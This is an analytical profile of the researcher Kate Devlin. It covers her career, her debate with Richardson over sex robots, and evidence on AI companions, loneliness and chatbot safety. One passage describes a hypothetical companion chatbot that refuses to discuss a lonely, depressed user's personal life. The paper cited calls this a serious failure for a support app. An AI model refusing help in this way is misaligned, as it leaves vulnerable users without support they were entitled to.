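# Kate Devlin on AI, intimacy with machines and UK AI policy

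## Kate Devlin's career, public roles and way of studying technology

Kate Devlin is Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at King's College London and the author of *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots* (2018). Her field is human–computer interaction, the study of how people use, understand and respond to computers. She has written most about why people form intimate attachments to machines and how those attachments affect them. She thinks designers should rethink sex robots and governments should not ban them. Sex robots are machines made for sexual or romantic use, usually human-shaped dolls with some movement or conversation. She also thinks that attachment to a chatbot usually does no harm, and that AI regulation should address the damage AI is already doing before the damage a far more powerful system might do.

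A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker intended that. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, exploited labour, environmental damage and loss of privacy.

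### From archaeology to AI

Devlin took her first degree in archaeology at Queen's University Belfast and, as she recalls in Humanists UK's *Humanism and the dawn of artificial intelligence* (2023), worked for a while as a digger. She then took a master's in computer science at Queen's and a PhD in the same subject at the University of Bristol, which she completed in 2004. The dates of her first two degrees are unclear. Her 2026 CV, *Professor Kate Devlin*, lists the archaeology degree as 2008–12 and the master's as 2018–20. Neither can be right, because the same CV lists her as starting the doctorate in 2000 and lecturing by 2006.

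Her research at Bristol dealt with computer reconstructions of ancient places. The images often looked real, but nobody had checked that they were accurate, and the lighting was usually wrong. Standard modelling software assumed daylight, fluorescent tubes or filament bulbs, so a room that its owners knew by lamplight appeared lit like a modern office. Devlin, Chalmers and Brown (2002) argued in *Predictive lighting and perception in archaeological representations* that archaeologists needed more than pretty pictures to draw any conclusions from reconstructions.

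The House of the Vettii in Pompeii, a Roman house with well-preserved wall paintings, served as a test case. In *Realistic Visualisation of the Pompeii Frescoes*, Devlin and Chalmers (2001) described how to build a three-dimensional model of the house from photographs and light it using measurements of real light sources. According to *Seeing the light*, a University of Bristol article about the work of Devlin, Veronica Sundstedt and Alan Chalmers, the group made tallow and beeswax candles, an animal-fat lamp and olive oil lamps, because each fuel burns with a different colour. They measured each flame with a spectroradiometer, an instrument that records how much light a source gives off at each wavelength. They then used these values in the computer model to calculate how the light would travel around the room and reflect between surfaces. This gave them an estimate of how the colours on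 a wall looked to the people who lived with them.

The method was careful but limited, since a spectroradiometer can measure the light an oil lamp casts on a red wall but not what a Roman dinner guest thought of the painting. In the same article, the University of Bristol warned against expecting a definitive explanation from archaeology and noted how easily modern preconceptions influence interpretations of the past.

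After two years as a postdoctoral researcher in Bristol's archaeology and anthropology department, Devlin moved in 2006 to the computing department at Goldsmiths, University of London, where she stayed until 2018. She taught human–computer interaction there from the start, before smartphones had arrived. In her interview with Humanists UK, she said that users have changed little since then, while technology and society have changed a great deal. Most of her research between 2015 and 2020 concerned intimacy and technology, and in that period she published *Turned On* and ran "sex tech" hackathons. Later she became interested in care, death and loss.

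King's College London appointed Devlin to its Department of Digital Humanities in 2018 and promoted her to reader in 2021 and professor in 2024. She also runs the university's Digital Futures Institute, which brings together researchers from different disciplines to study how to live well with technology and has published a survey of public attitudes to AI. King's announced her appointment on 11 December 2024 in *Professor Kate Devlin appointed Chair-Director of the Digital Futures Institute*, and she took up the post on 1 January 2025.

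### Two publicly funded programmes

Devlin moved from studying intimacy with machines into AI policy largely through two research programmes. The University of Southampton led both, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, funded them.

Devlin was Advocacy and Engagement Director of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, which ran from 2020 to 2024, and worked on its public side. Autonomous systems are machines or software, such as driverless cars and drones, that take in information, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. The University of Southampton ran the Hub with King's and the University of Nottingham. The Hub's allocation was £12 million, according to Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020); the £33 million sometimes attributed to it was the budget of the whole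 Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Its job was to coordinate six research groups, called nodes, and to give government and the public somewhere to bring questions. It aimed for systems that both deserve trust and receive it. These are separate problems because people may refuse a safe machine or rely on a bad one. Devlin also did some of the Hub's research, including a 2023 paper on autonomous systems for cats, written with artists and computer scientists.

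Responsible AI UK began in 2023 with four years of funding. "Responsible AI" here means research and practice intended to make AI serve people and be accountable to them. The consortium, led by Gopal Ramchurn of Southampton, funds research, runs training for the public and industry, publishes white papers and gives policymakers evidence. UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* describes its three main projects, which received about £3.5 million each. One examines what happens when police and courts act on uncertain AI predictions, another studies the limits of large language models in medicine and law, and the third is building tools to help people with no background in AI take part in auditing it.

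Devlin leads the King's College London part of Responsible AI UK, and the university's *King's awarded £5m UKRI funding for AI research* (2023) puts that part's funding at £5 million. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Kate Devlin* lists her as deputy chair of its work on public engagement, outreach and policy. Publicity for her talks sometimes calls her "co-lead" of the whole programme, which slightly overstates her role, since Ramchurn is its chief executive and principal investigator. Her CV gives the programme's total funding as £32 million, while UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* and King's both give £31 million. UKRI's figure is safer because it is the funder. The extra £4 million that UKRI committed later does not explain the difference.

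The funding is relevant to Devlin's criticism of the AI industry because she makes it from inside a programme that UKRI presents as part of the government's plan to turn Britain into an AI "powerhouse". She isn't an outsider to that plan, though her role in the programme doesn't make her a spokesperson for it.

### Boards, commissions and advice to government

Devlin has been a non-executive director of the Open Rights Group since 2019. The group campaigns for privacy and free speech online, lobbies, and sometimes goes to court. According to the group's *Who We Are*, its board oversees the organisation and directors are unpaid. She therefore shares responsibility for a body that regularly opposes government policy on surveillance and data.

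In July 2022 Devlin became a patron of Humanists UK, a charity for non-religious people. Its patrons, who numbered nearly 200 according to Humanists UK (2022), support it with their expertise and public profile. Devlin connects her humanism, and some of her politics, with growing up in Northern Ireland with a Catholic father and a Protestant mother. She told Humanists UK in 2023 that she was tired of hearing that AI developers were "playing god". She said that AI development, like organised religion, is a struggle over power.

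Devlin represents Humanists UK on the AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission, which brings religious and civil organisations into discussions of AI regulation. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace launched the Commission in London in December 2023 with help from a British consultancy, the Good Faith Partnership. Shehadi (2023) reported in *Faith initiative backed by Abu Dhabi peace forum aims to shape AI* that the Commission wanted to stop large technology companies from steering the conversation towards existential risk, and that it would present its findings to the British and Emirati governments. Devlin spoke at the time about biased systems, cheap content moderation in poorer countries and the mining behind the hardware. The Commission started from a position close to hers, so its agreement with her is weak evidence that she is right. Her CV dates her appointment to 2023, while a King's database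 dates it to 31 January 2024. The earlier date fits a little better with Shehadi's report that she spoke for Humanists UK in December 2023.

Her newest appointment is to the College of Experts at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. The College launched on 18 June 2026. King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts* (2026) reports that the department chose 71 members from nearly 1,200 applicants. Members give up to five days a year. DSIT's recruitment advert describes an unpaid role lasting roughly 18 months, in which members review papers, join roundtables, test the assumptions behind a project and warn of risks early.

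None of this gives Devlin a vote on AI policy. Officials decide when to consult a member of the College, and ministers can ignore the advice. In December 2024 she also appeared before the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers that cannot make law. Big Innovation Centre's *AI and Our Spiritual and Cultural Lives* (2025) lists her as one of several people who gave evidence, alongside the Bishop of Oxford and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

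Devlin advised on the drafting of the Luxembourg Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Human Values, which members of Humanists International adopted in 2025. Humanists UK's *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations* (2026) reports that Lord Cashman then recommended it to the government during a House of Lords debate. Her influence here was limited, because the government did not have to act on the recommendation. She has direct authority in her other roles, where she runs an institute, leads a university's share of a research programme and helps to govern a campaign group.

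### What laboratory experiments miss

In November 2026 Devlin described on openDemocracy's podcast *Change My Mind* how her view of studying people and technology had changed. According to the summary in openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), she no longer believed the scientific method was absolutely objective, after coming to see that controlled laboratory experiments fail to capture how people really use technology.

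Of the two claims in that summary, the one about laboratories is much easier to defend. If researchers randomly give half their volunteers a chatbot and the other half a diary, then compare the two groups' moods an hour later, a clear difference probably comes from the chatbot, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. But an hour with an unfamiliar chatbot in a university room is very different from months of private conversation at home. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members, found that relationships often grew unintentionally out of using a chatbot for something practical, a stage left out of experiments that assign people a "companion".

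This is a good objection to laboratory studies but a weaker one to experiments in general. Researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot at home for weeks, which keeps the comparison fair and removes much of the artificial setting. The objection also doesn't show that science lacks objectivity, because a laboratory result can be sound for the laboratory even if we can learn little from it about the bedroom. To support the larger claim, Devlin would need a further argument, for instance that researchers' values shape which questions they ask and what they count as harm. That is plausible, but it applies to interviewers as well.

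The question matters in practice because much of the evidence behind Devlin's view of AI companions comes from interviews and forum posts, which are good at showing how something happens. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, used Reddit discussions to examine how support develops in the exchange between user and chatbot, which studies of before-and-after loneliness scores tend to leave out. Posts can also reveal things that researchers would not have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found users of the companion app Replika who felt that it had its own needs and that they had to look after it. This is projection, which means attributing thoughts or feelings to something that may have none, and here it came with emotional dependence and harm.

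Such material cannot show how common any of this is. Laestadius examined 582 posts from a Replika forum, selected for their relevance to mental health. *My Boyfriend is AI* drew on the top posts in a community built around having an AI partner, and reported members' accounts of therapeutic benefit. The choice of posts may explain much of why harm is more prominent in the first study and comfort in the second. Interviews have the same problem. Manoli, Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues (2025), in *She's Like a Person but Better*, surveyed 204 people and interviewed 30, all of them heavy users of ChatGPT or Replika. Such a sample is unlikely to include people who tried a companion for a week and found it dull, or who gave it up because it made them miserable.

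It is harder still to establish cause. If users of companions write more about loneliness, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought out a chatbot. Statistical techniques called causal-inference methods can help narrow this down without an experiment. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied them to Reddit posts and added 15 interviews. The posts showed more expression of emotion and grief and more attention to other people, but also more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The interviews helped to explain these mixed results, as people described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, along with over-reliance and withdrawal. However, the language of a post is an indirect measure of how its writer is doing.

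Credible accounts from some users are enough to support Devlin's claim that some people find real comfort in a chatbot, and such accounts exist. Her claim that attachment is *usually* harmless is about proportions. Supporting it requires studies that follow users, including light users and people who stopped, for long enough to see what happened to them, and compare them with similar people who never started.

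## Sex robots: whether to ban them or design them differently

Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist of robotics at De Montfort University in Leicester, launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in September 2015. She modelled it on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes automated weapons. Devlin published a reply the same month. The press treated the two women as opponents, though they agree on much.

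### Richardson's case

*The Asymmetrical 'Relationship'*, Richardson's position paper behind the campaign, begins with the claim that advocates of sex robots take prostitution as their model. Her main evidence is a book in which David Levy draws explicit parallels between paying a prostitute and buying a machine. *Sex Robot Matters* (Richardson, 2017) also cites a paper by Levy and Hugh Loebner, the sponsor of a chatbot contest, on robots as alternatives to human sex workers. Loebner had said openly that he paid for sex as he paid for food and clothing. Richardson stresses that Levy and Loebner made the comparison themselves and that she only took them at their word.

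Richardson then argues that prostitution treats a person as a thing, because only the buyer's wishes count. In a study she quotes, one sex buyer compared the experience to renting a girlfriend, and another said he felt sorry for the women but wanted it anyway. She takes empathy to mean recognising and responding to what another person really thinks and feels, and argues that a man has to switch it off to buy sex.

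She concludes that sex robots will strengthen this attitude. She accepts that nobody can harm a machine, but she worries that makers and buyers will come to think it normal for only one side of a relationship to matter, and will carry that over to women. She also rejects the hope that robots would shrink the sex trade. She points out that sex dolls and vibrators were already on sale when the share of men who said they had ever paid for sex rose from 5.6% in 1990 to 8.8% in 2000. That is a fair reason to doubt that substitutes reduce demand, but much else changed in those ten years, and we cannot tell from the figures what would have happened without the substitutes.

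The claim about prostitution has drawn the most criticism. In *Should society accept sex robots?*, Hancock (2020) wrote that she had once worked with the campaign and accepted its analogy, which her research with women who sold sex on the street seemed to confirm. She gave the analogy up after studying women who worked indoors and through agencies, because their conditions were so different. Her argument rests partly on her own experience, and neither she nor Richardson shows how common each kind of encounter is. But Richardson's claim is about what prostitution always is, so exceptions weaken it.

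They may not weaken her conclusion about robots. In *Property, Personhood, and the End of Love*, Caon (2026) accepted that sex work varies widely but still found Richardson persuasive on sex robots. A robot built to comply can imitate only a one-sided encounter, because it cannot set terms or refuse a client as some sex workers do.

### Devlin's reply and Richardson's answers

Devlin (2015) agreed in *In defence of sex machines* that society already had enough sexism and objectification, and that someone should challenge Levy's picture of robots as substitute sex workers. She also thought the discussion Richardson had called for, on the ethics of gender and sex in robotics, was long overdue. But she opposed a ban because she thought it would end that discussion before most people had joined it, and would build prudishness into technology just as designers were trying to keep sexism out. She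 called a machine "a blank slate" and asked why a sex robot should have to be male or female at all. She also wanted researchers to look into therapeutic uses, including the treatment of sex offenders.

The charge that the campaign demanded silence was a little harsh. Richardson does not ask for a law in her paper, and she lists wider discussion of prostitution among roboticists as one of the campaign's purposes. But the campaign called on its website for organised opposition to the development of sex robots, which people could reasonably take as a call for a ban.

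Devlin did not dispute that prostitution treats a person as a thing. She did not need to, because if designers have copied a bad model, they can drop it. The two women disagree about whether a sex robot can ever be free of that model, and Richardson thinks it cannot. In *Who's Afraid of Sex Robots?*, a 2021 interview for the feminist organisation FiLiA, she said that sex robots exist because men dehumanise women and could not exist in any other context. On this view, it makes no difference if a particular owner is gentle with his doll.

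That is hard to reconcile with her earlier comments on vibrators. She told Murphy (2017), in *Kathleen Richardson makes the case against sex robots*, that nineteenth-century doctors developed the vibrator to treat women for "hysteria", and that it later lost those associations. If vibrators can lose their original associations, she needs to explain why sex robots can't. By 2021 she had also hardened her view of vibrators, and thought women should throw them away.

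Her colleague Charlotta Odlind gave FiLiA a better reason. Companies sell dolls with a name, a life story and sometimes a sister, but nobody sells a vibrator as a man with a name and hobbies. On this reasoning, the objection is to machines sold as partners rather than to sexual gadgets. Richardson had made much the same point to Murphy in 2017, when she said her concern was the idea of a relationship with an object. That objection doesn't apply to a device with no face or name, which is what Devlin would like designers to make.

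Richardson's aims have shifted too. She told Murphy that she was not campaigning for a ban, because it would not make "a blind bit of difference" to the objectification of women. She wanted to abolish the sex trade. By 2021 the campaign's stated goals included abolishing sex robots in the form of women and girls, and Richardson wanted to abolish sex dolls as well. When FiLiA's interviewer asked whether the law should prohibit development, production, marketing or purchase, Richardson did not choose among them and answered that the harm lay in the object itself.

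The legal scholar John Danaher complained about this vagueness at a London event with Devlin. According to Brown's *Anti-Sex Robot Activists Might Be Wrong About the Future*, Danaher accused the campaign of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. A campaigner in the audience replied that formal logic was the wrong way to judge activism. But anyone who wants to abolish a product has to say what the law would forbid, even if the campaigner's reply may be true of a slogan.

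Richardson and Odlind (2022), in *Man-Made Women*, answered Devlin by name, listing her among the academics who credit these machines with therapeutic and social benefits. They hold that sex is a mutual act between people, so nobody can have it with an object, which is why they had renamed the campaign the Campaign Against Porn Robots in 2021. In her latest book, *Sex Robots: The End of Love* (2025), Richardson also criticises thinkers who blur the line between human and machine, because she believes this lets companies pass objects off as companions. Devlin had praised that kind of thinking in 2015, recommending Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* for imagining a world where the line between natural and artificial life has faded. Caon judged Richardson's book strong as ethics but too deterministic as sociology, since it treats pornography and prostitution as if each were uniform.

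### *Turned On*

Devlin's fullest statement of her own position is *Turned On*, which begins in the ancient world. Fantasy Literature's article on the book quotes her on Laodamia, who in Greek myth commissioned a bronze likeness of her dead husband and took it to bed. Richardson prefers the story of Pygmalion, the sculptor who grew disgusted with prostitutes and carved an ivory woman. Each writer has picked a myth that suits her argument. Laodamia acts out of grief, so her story is at least a counterexample to the idea that every artificial lover starts with contempt for women.

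The book then describes the robots that had been built. The most advanced one Devlin saw was Harmony, made by the Californian company Abyss Creations, which was already selling lifelike sex dolls under the name RealDoll. Harmony could smile, blink, turn its head and hold a simple conversation. Devlin told New Humanist during the pandemic that the owner adjusted its personality in an app, choosing, for instance, a flirtatious or jokey manner. Harmony could not stand up or move below the neck, and she compared it to "a very expensive giant Barbie doll".

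Since hardly anyone owned a sex robot, Devlin talked to people who owned ordinary sex dolls. They gave their dolls names and life stories, dressed them and photographed them. When she asked what they wanted the world to know, they usually said that it wasn't about sex. Devlin (2017), in *The rise of the ‘sex robot’*, reported that some had turned to a doll because a spouse's chronic illness had ended their sex life, and others because a relationship had ended badly and a doll felt safe. Many had made friends with other owners through online forums, and some of those friendships continued offline.

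Devlin doesn't expect sex robots to replace human relationships, for three reasons. A convincing humanlike robot is extremely hard to build. Owners know they are dealing with a machine and put it in a category of its own, as soldiers do with military robots. People also have an inborn drive to seek each other out. These reasons are persuasive against the tabloid prediction that robots will end human love, but less so against the smaller worry that some lonely people will stop looking for a partner because a machine is good enough. Devlin grants that this may happen and says it isn't her place to judge those people.

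Reviewers mostly liked Devlin's book. In Undark's *The Brave New World of Sex Robots* (2019), the science writer Mark Wolverton praised its humour and its explanations of machine learning, but complained of "somewhat heavy-handed feminist polemics" and doubted that male objectification was the only reason for all the idealised female robots. The Times (excerpted in Book Marks' *Turned On*) said Devlin made readers understand sex robots' makers and users instead of laughing at them, but found the book "a bit shapeless". Hilary Lamb, in Engineering and Technology (excerpted in Book Marks' *Hilary Lamb*), called the first half witty but familiar to anyone who knew the field, and preferred the more inventive second half.

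Only Wolverton's complaint bears on the argument. Devlin does offer another explanation for the female robots, that their makers were serving existing customers. But if those customers want robots shaped like women, better designers alone will not get rid of that shape.

### Doll owners and violence

Asked whether men use dolls as an outlet for violence, Devlin told New Humanist that she "never saw any evidence of that at all". This is weak evidence about doll owners in general, though there is no reason to doubt that it is what she saw. Owners who agree to discuss a stigmatised habit with a sympathetic researcher will want to present it well, and a man who is violent towards his doll or his girlfriend is unlikely to volunteer. Devlin also had no comparison group of similar men without dolls. Even if a man is truly tender towards his doll, we can infer little about how he treats women, because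 a doll never argues with him or turns him down.

Richardson's evidence has the opposite bias. She told FiLiA that men who are open about their dolls are also open about paying for sex, and she asked women whose partners had brought a doll home to get in touch. These women could describe things that owners would hide, but those who respond to a campaign against dolls will mostly be those with complaints.

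Devlin also compares sex robots to pornography, arguing that the huge growth in its supply online has brought no matching rise in sexual violence. This argument has the same flaw as Richardson's figures on paying for sex. National trends have many causes, so pornography could increase sexual violence while other factors reduce it.

The psychologists Harper, Lievesley and Wanless have since compared 158 sex doll owners with 135 non-owners in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls*. The groups were alike on most psychological traits, and the owners scored lower on proclivity to sexual aggression. However, owners were more likely to regard women as unknowable and the world as dangerous, and they had lower sexual self-esteem. The researchers found no evidence that owners posed a greater sexual risk.

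This is better evidence than Devlin had, and on violence it supports her. But according to PsyPost's *Owners of sex dolls are less prone to sexual aggression*, the sample was fairly small, the data were self-reported, and the design could not separate cause from effect. The finding about attitudes is awkward for Devlin because Richardson writes mainly about attitudes, though the men may have thought of women that way before they bought a doll.

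No study of owners could completely refute Richardson, because part of her claim is that dolls change how a whole society regards women, even among men who have never touched one. To test that, researchers would have to study people who don't own dolls, and it isn't obvious what they would measure.

In 2017 Devlin called the idea of child sex robots abhorrent, but she wanted research into whether they might keep people who are attracted to children from offending. She described the existing evidence as inconclusive. So far, research on child-like sex dolls gives clinicians no grounds for prescribing them. *Exploring the ownership of child-like sex dolls*, by Harper and Lievesley, later compared 85 owners with 120 people who were attracted to children and owned no such dolls. The owners reported less sexual preoccupation and less arousal at hypothetical scenarios of abuse, but they also reported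 more sexually objectifying behaviour and expected to enjoy sexual encounters with children more. Caon's review of the wider literature found no demonstrated therapeutic benefit and cited a warning that the dolls may desensitise their users.

### Gendered machines and the hackathons

Devlin thinks sex robots look as they do because their makers came from the sex doll trade, whose customers are mostly straight men with money to spend. Hardly anyone had asked who else might want a sex robot or why. The designs also followed fiction. In 2015 she complained that films such as *Her* and *Ex Machina* had popularised a male view of the subject, and she has since written a chapter with Olivia Belton on fembots, the female robots of fiction.

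She sees the same habits in ordinary products, which she discussed again in her 2023 chapter "Power in AI". Smartphones suit men's hands and pockets. Apple released a health tracker that couldn't record menstruation, which she considers bad business as well as sexism. Voice assistants began with female voices, she told New Humanist, "because men like to tell women what to do". That is a guess about motive, and companies may have chosen the voices their customers said they liked. Gender would still be a factor, but the designers would be less to blame. The health tracker is better evidence, because no customer preference explains leaving out something that half the population might want to record.

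To show that designers had other options, Devlin ran two hackathons, events at which teams build prototypes in about 24 hours. Both took place at Goldsmiths, the first in 2016 and the second, previewed in Wilton's *Beyond sex robots*, in November 2017. More than 50 people took part, including psychologists, artists, musicians and engineers.

One team made soft tentacles about the size of a hand. The user placed them anywhere on the body and squeezed a controller to inflate them, which made them curl around the limb. Another team sewed sensors into a short piece of fabric that people wore against the skin in a virtual reality scene. When virtual rose petals fell from the ceiling, the wearer felt them land. A third device was a set of tubes that wrapped around the body and inflated at the flick of a switch to make the wearer feel hugged.

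Devlin (2018) wrote that these ideas were far more interesting than a life-size doll, and that sex robots would do better not to look human. The prototypes show that intimate technology need not copy a woman's body. But they were made in a day, and they aren't evidence that anyone would buy such a device or find comfort in it for longer than an evening. The prototypes also fall outside Richardson's definition of a sex robot, which covers only machines in the form of women or children, so she could welcome the inflatable tubes and still oppose Harmony.

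Devlin's arguments for redesigning sex robots and for leaving doll owners alone are both reasonable, but the redesign would do little for those owners. They want somebody to name, dress and talk to, which a tentacle-shaped device can't offer. If she is right that they mainly want company, the designs she likes best will appeal to other people, and the doll makers will keep their current customers.

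Money is another obstacle. Devlin told New Humanist that many venture capitalists refuse to fund anything with adult content. She also said that the Consumer Electronics Show, a large American trade fair, gave an innovation prize to a company that made a robotic vibrator and then barred the company from exhibiting, although the show had allowed a sex robot on stage.

### What reached the market

In 2017 Devlin wrote that the sex robot was becoming commercially viable. The next year she reported that Harmony was the first on sale. Yet during the pandemic she told New Humanist that there were still no commercially available sex robots. The last two statements are consistent only if a doll with a moving head counts as a robot in the earlier one but not the later one. Richardson regards a sex robot as a sex doll with some technology added, and says that companies began to relabel their dolls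 as robots once the public became interested in AI.

Richardson was more accurate about the hardware. In 2017 she predicted that the machines would end up as museum pieces because humanlike robots are so hard to build. Five years later she and Odlind still called them a niche product, with prices from about $1,000 to $100,000. Dolls had spread further, and businesses had opened doll brothels in Barcelona, Berlin and Moscow. The redesign Devlin hoped for has not taken over the market either. Caon found in 2026 that sex robots still overwhelmingly followed the conventions of mainstream pornography, and that male ones had almost no market.

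Both women's predictions about software were more accurate. Richardson told Murphy in 2017 that within five years it might be normal for people to find an AI at the other end of the line when they expected a human. In an interview with Luz in *Will Sex Robots Cure The ‘Incel’ Phenomenon?*, Devlin predicted AI companions that people could talk dirty to. Harmony's personality already worked without the doll, as a phone app that anyone could download, and artificial partners found a large public as chatbots without bodies.

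## AI companions: attachment, harm and the protection of young people

Devlin takes much the same view of people who love a chatbot as she does of doll owners. She thinks most people in both groups know that the chatbot or doll is not a person, and that many are happier for having it. She gave her reasons most fully in *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, a July 2026 Byline Times interview with the newspaper's editor.

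Devlin starts from an old finding in human–computer interaction, that people respond socially to machines even when they know better. The machine feels nothing in return, because a large language model only predicts what a person might plausibly write and, in her view, nothing in it is conscious. She thinks most users know this and suspend their disbelief. They project thoughts and feelings onto the chatbot, as readers do with a character in a novel or fans with a celebrity who has never heard of them. Devlin sees nothing wrong with that if it makes someone happy, but she considers it a problem when it damages the person's daily life.

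The comparison with fiction describes users' feelings better than it describes the product. Unlike *Anna Karenina*, a chatbot responds differently depending on what each user has told it, and its maker can change it overnight. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), which Devlin co-wrote, describes an update after which the companion app Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances. Some users said the change had hurt them, and some said it had hurt their companion. Devlin acknowledges that a machine that talks back is new, but the company's control over how it responds may matter more.

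Devlin's test is whether using an AI companion damages a person's daily life. This leaves adults free to make their own choices, but it relies on somebody noticing the damage. A man who talks to a companion every evening and slowly stops calling his friends may be content each time and so not notice the harm.

### Whether a chatbot could feel anything

Devlin is firmer about machine consciousness in interviews than in the paper, where she and her co-authors assumed that present systems feel nothing, called this the prevailing view, and noted that the question is still debated.

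In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers judged that the models of the time probably weren't conscious. But he argued that their successors might be, because engineers could add much of what the models lacked, such as senses and unified goals. Devlin rules out consciousness because the model is only predicting words. That explains how the model produces text, but not whether it experiences anything in the process, just as a description of neurons firing doesn't settle whether a brain experiences anything.

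Devlin's account of attachment holds whether or not AI companions have feelings, since people project feelings onto dolls that certainly have none. But if companions could suffer, their wellbeing would be a concern as well as that of their users.

### "My one is real"

During the pandemic, Devlin told New Humanist that "there's no deception going on" when people bond with machines. In 2026 she reported that people were telling her, "I know it's not real, but my one is real," which she had never heard before.

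Some of them may mean only that their feelings are real, or that the relationship matters to them as much as a human one. Neither involves a false belief. But the remark could also mean that other chatbots are machines while this one is somebody. If Devlin is right about consciousness, that belief is mistaken, though people can hold it while knowing how chatbots work. She didn't tell Byline Times how many people had said it or what they meant.

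If even a few of them mean it this way, her earlier claim is too sweeping. Labels warning that chatbots have no feelings would also be less useful, because these users already accept that about every chatbot except their own.

People can deceive themselves without anyone else misleading them, so the remark alone doesn't show that the companies did anything wrong. But users can also be wrong about whose interests a companion serves. Someone may understand that it is software and still not realise that its maker earns more when conversations go on longer. Devlin's comparison with fiction doesn't account for this incentive, because a novelist gains nothing when someone reads for longer.

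### Use and loneliness

Devlin told Byline Times that 4% of people in the UK use chatbots for emotional purposes every day, correctly quoting the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. That is about 2.2 million of the country's roughly 55 million adults. The Institute also found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction at some point. These categories are broad enough to include anyone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day at work, so not all of the 2.2 million have an AI partner.

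The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports similar findings from a representative survey of 2,000 UK adults in December 2025. It found that 31% of regular users of large language models turned to them for personal and emotional support. A quarter had what they considered meaningful conversations with them at least occasionally, and 38% of respondents trusted them for relationship advice. The survey measured use and trust, but not whether anyone felt less lonely afterwards.

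Fang and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They assigned some participants to a text chatbot and others to one of two voice versions, and varied whether the conversations were personal. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at easing loneliness, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. Across groups, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with other people.

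This is a warning about heavy use, but it doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and largely let participants decide how much to use it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't settle Devlin's claim that attachment is usually harmless.

### Deaths and "edge" cases

Devlin calls suicides linked to chatbots "edge" cases, a tiny number compared with the many millions of users, and adds that nobody should dismiss them. Reported deaths are few relative to ChatGPT's whole user base, but most of those users want help with everyday tasks such as emails or recipes. Their safety is weak evidence of how safe chatbots are for someone who talks to one about wanting to die. It would be fairer to compare the deaths with the number of people who use chatbots while in distress.

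There are a lot of those people. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, as Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reported. That gives:

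800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users, some of whom were also in the first group, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. About 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

These figures count people whose conversations raised concern. They don't show how many died or whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. Many would have felt the same without it, and some may have found help through it. The estimate is also unreliable because such conversations are rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged just one user in a thousand, the count would rise by 800,000. OpenAI warned about such false alarms, and its system will also have missed people.

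"Edge case" also suggests a rare event, but one known weakness, less reliable safeguards in long conversations, affects ordinary use of a companion. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI described its work on this problem. By October 2025 it was reporting over 95% reliability in deliberately difficult tests of long conversations. That is a real improvement, but people want companions for long conversations, so the remaining failures matter.

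Nobody outside the companies can say how often such failures lead to harm, and Devlin is right to complain about this. The companies don't share their records of what users do with researchers, who have to rely on forum posts and self-reports. OpenAI published estimates in October, but it decided what to count, and outsiders couldn't repeat the count.

The complaint also limits her own argument. If researchers can't see the records, neither she nor her critics can know whether attachment is usually harmless.

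### Matching a chatbot's conduct to its role

*Relational Norms* has more than 60 authors, so it doesn't reflect only Devlin's views. But it is more detailed than her interviews on how an AI companion should behave.

Earp and colleagues first describe relationships between people using four functions. Care means helping someone because they need it, without expecting a particular favour back. Transaction means giving in return for something comparable. Hierarchy means one person has legitimate authority over another, and mating covers sexual and romantic bonds. Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and discourages others. For example, close friends look after each other without keeping track of favours, and a boss may give employees orders but shouldn't flirt with them.

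The paper then describes a hypothetical user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests he look elsewhere. That would be a reasonable limit for a maths tutor, but a serious failure in an app that screens people for mental health problems. The paper concludes that developers should decide what role a system has and make it behave accordingly.

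They also point out that nearly every relationship with a chatbot involves a third party, the company that runs it. They compare this with parents who hire a nanny. The parents pay for care, but they also love the child and would prepare the child if they had to let the nanny go. A company has no such concern for its users, and it has a financial reason to keep them coming back.

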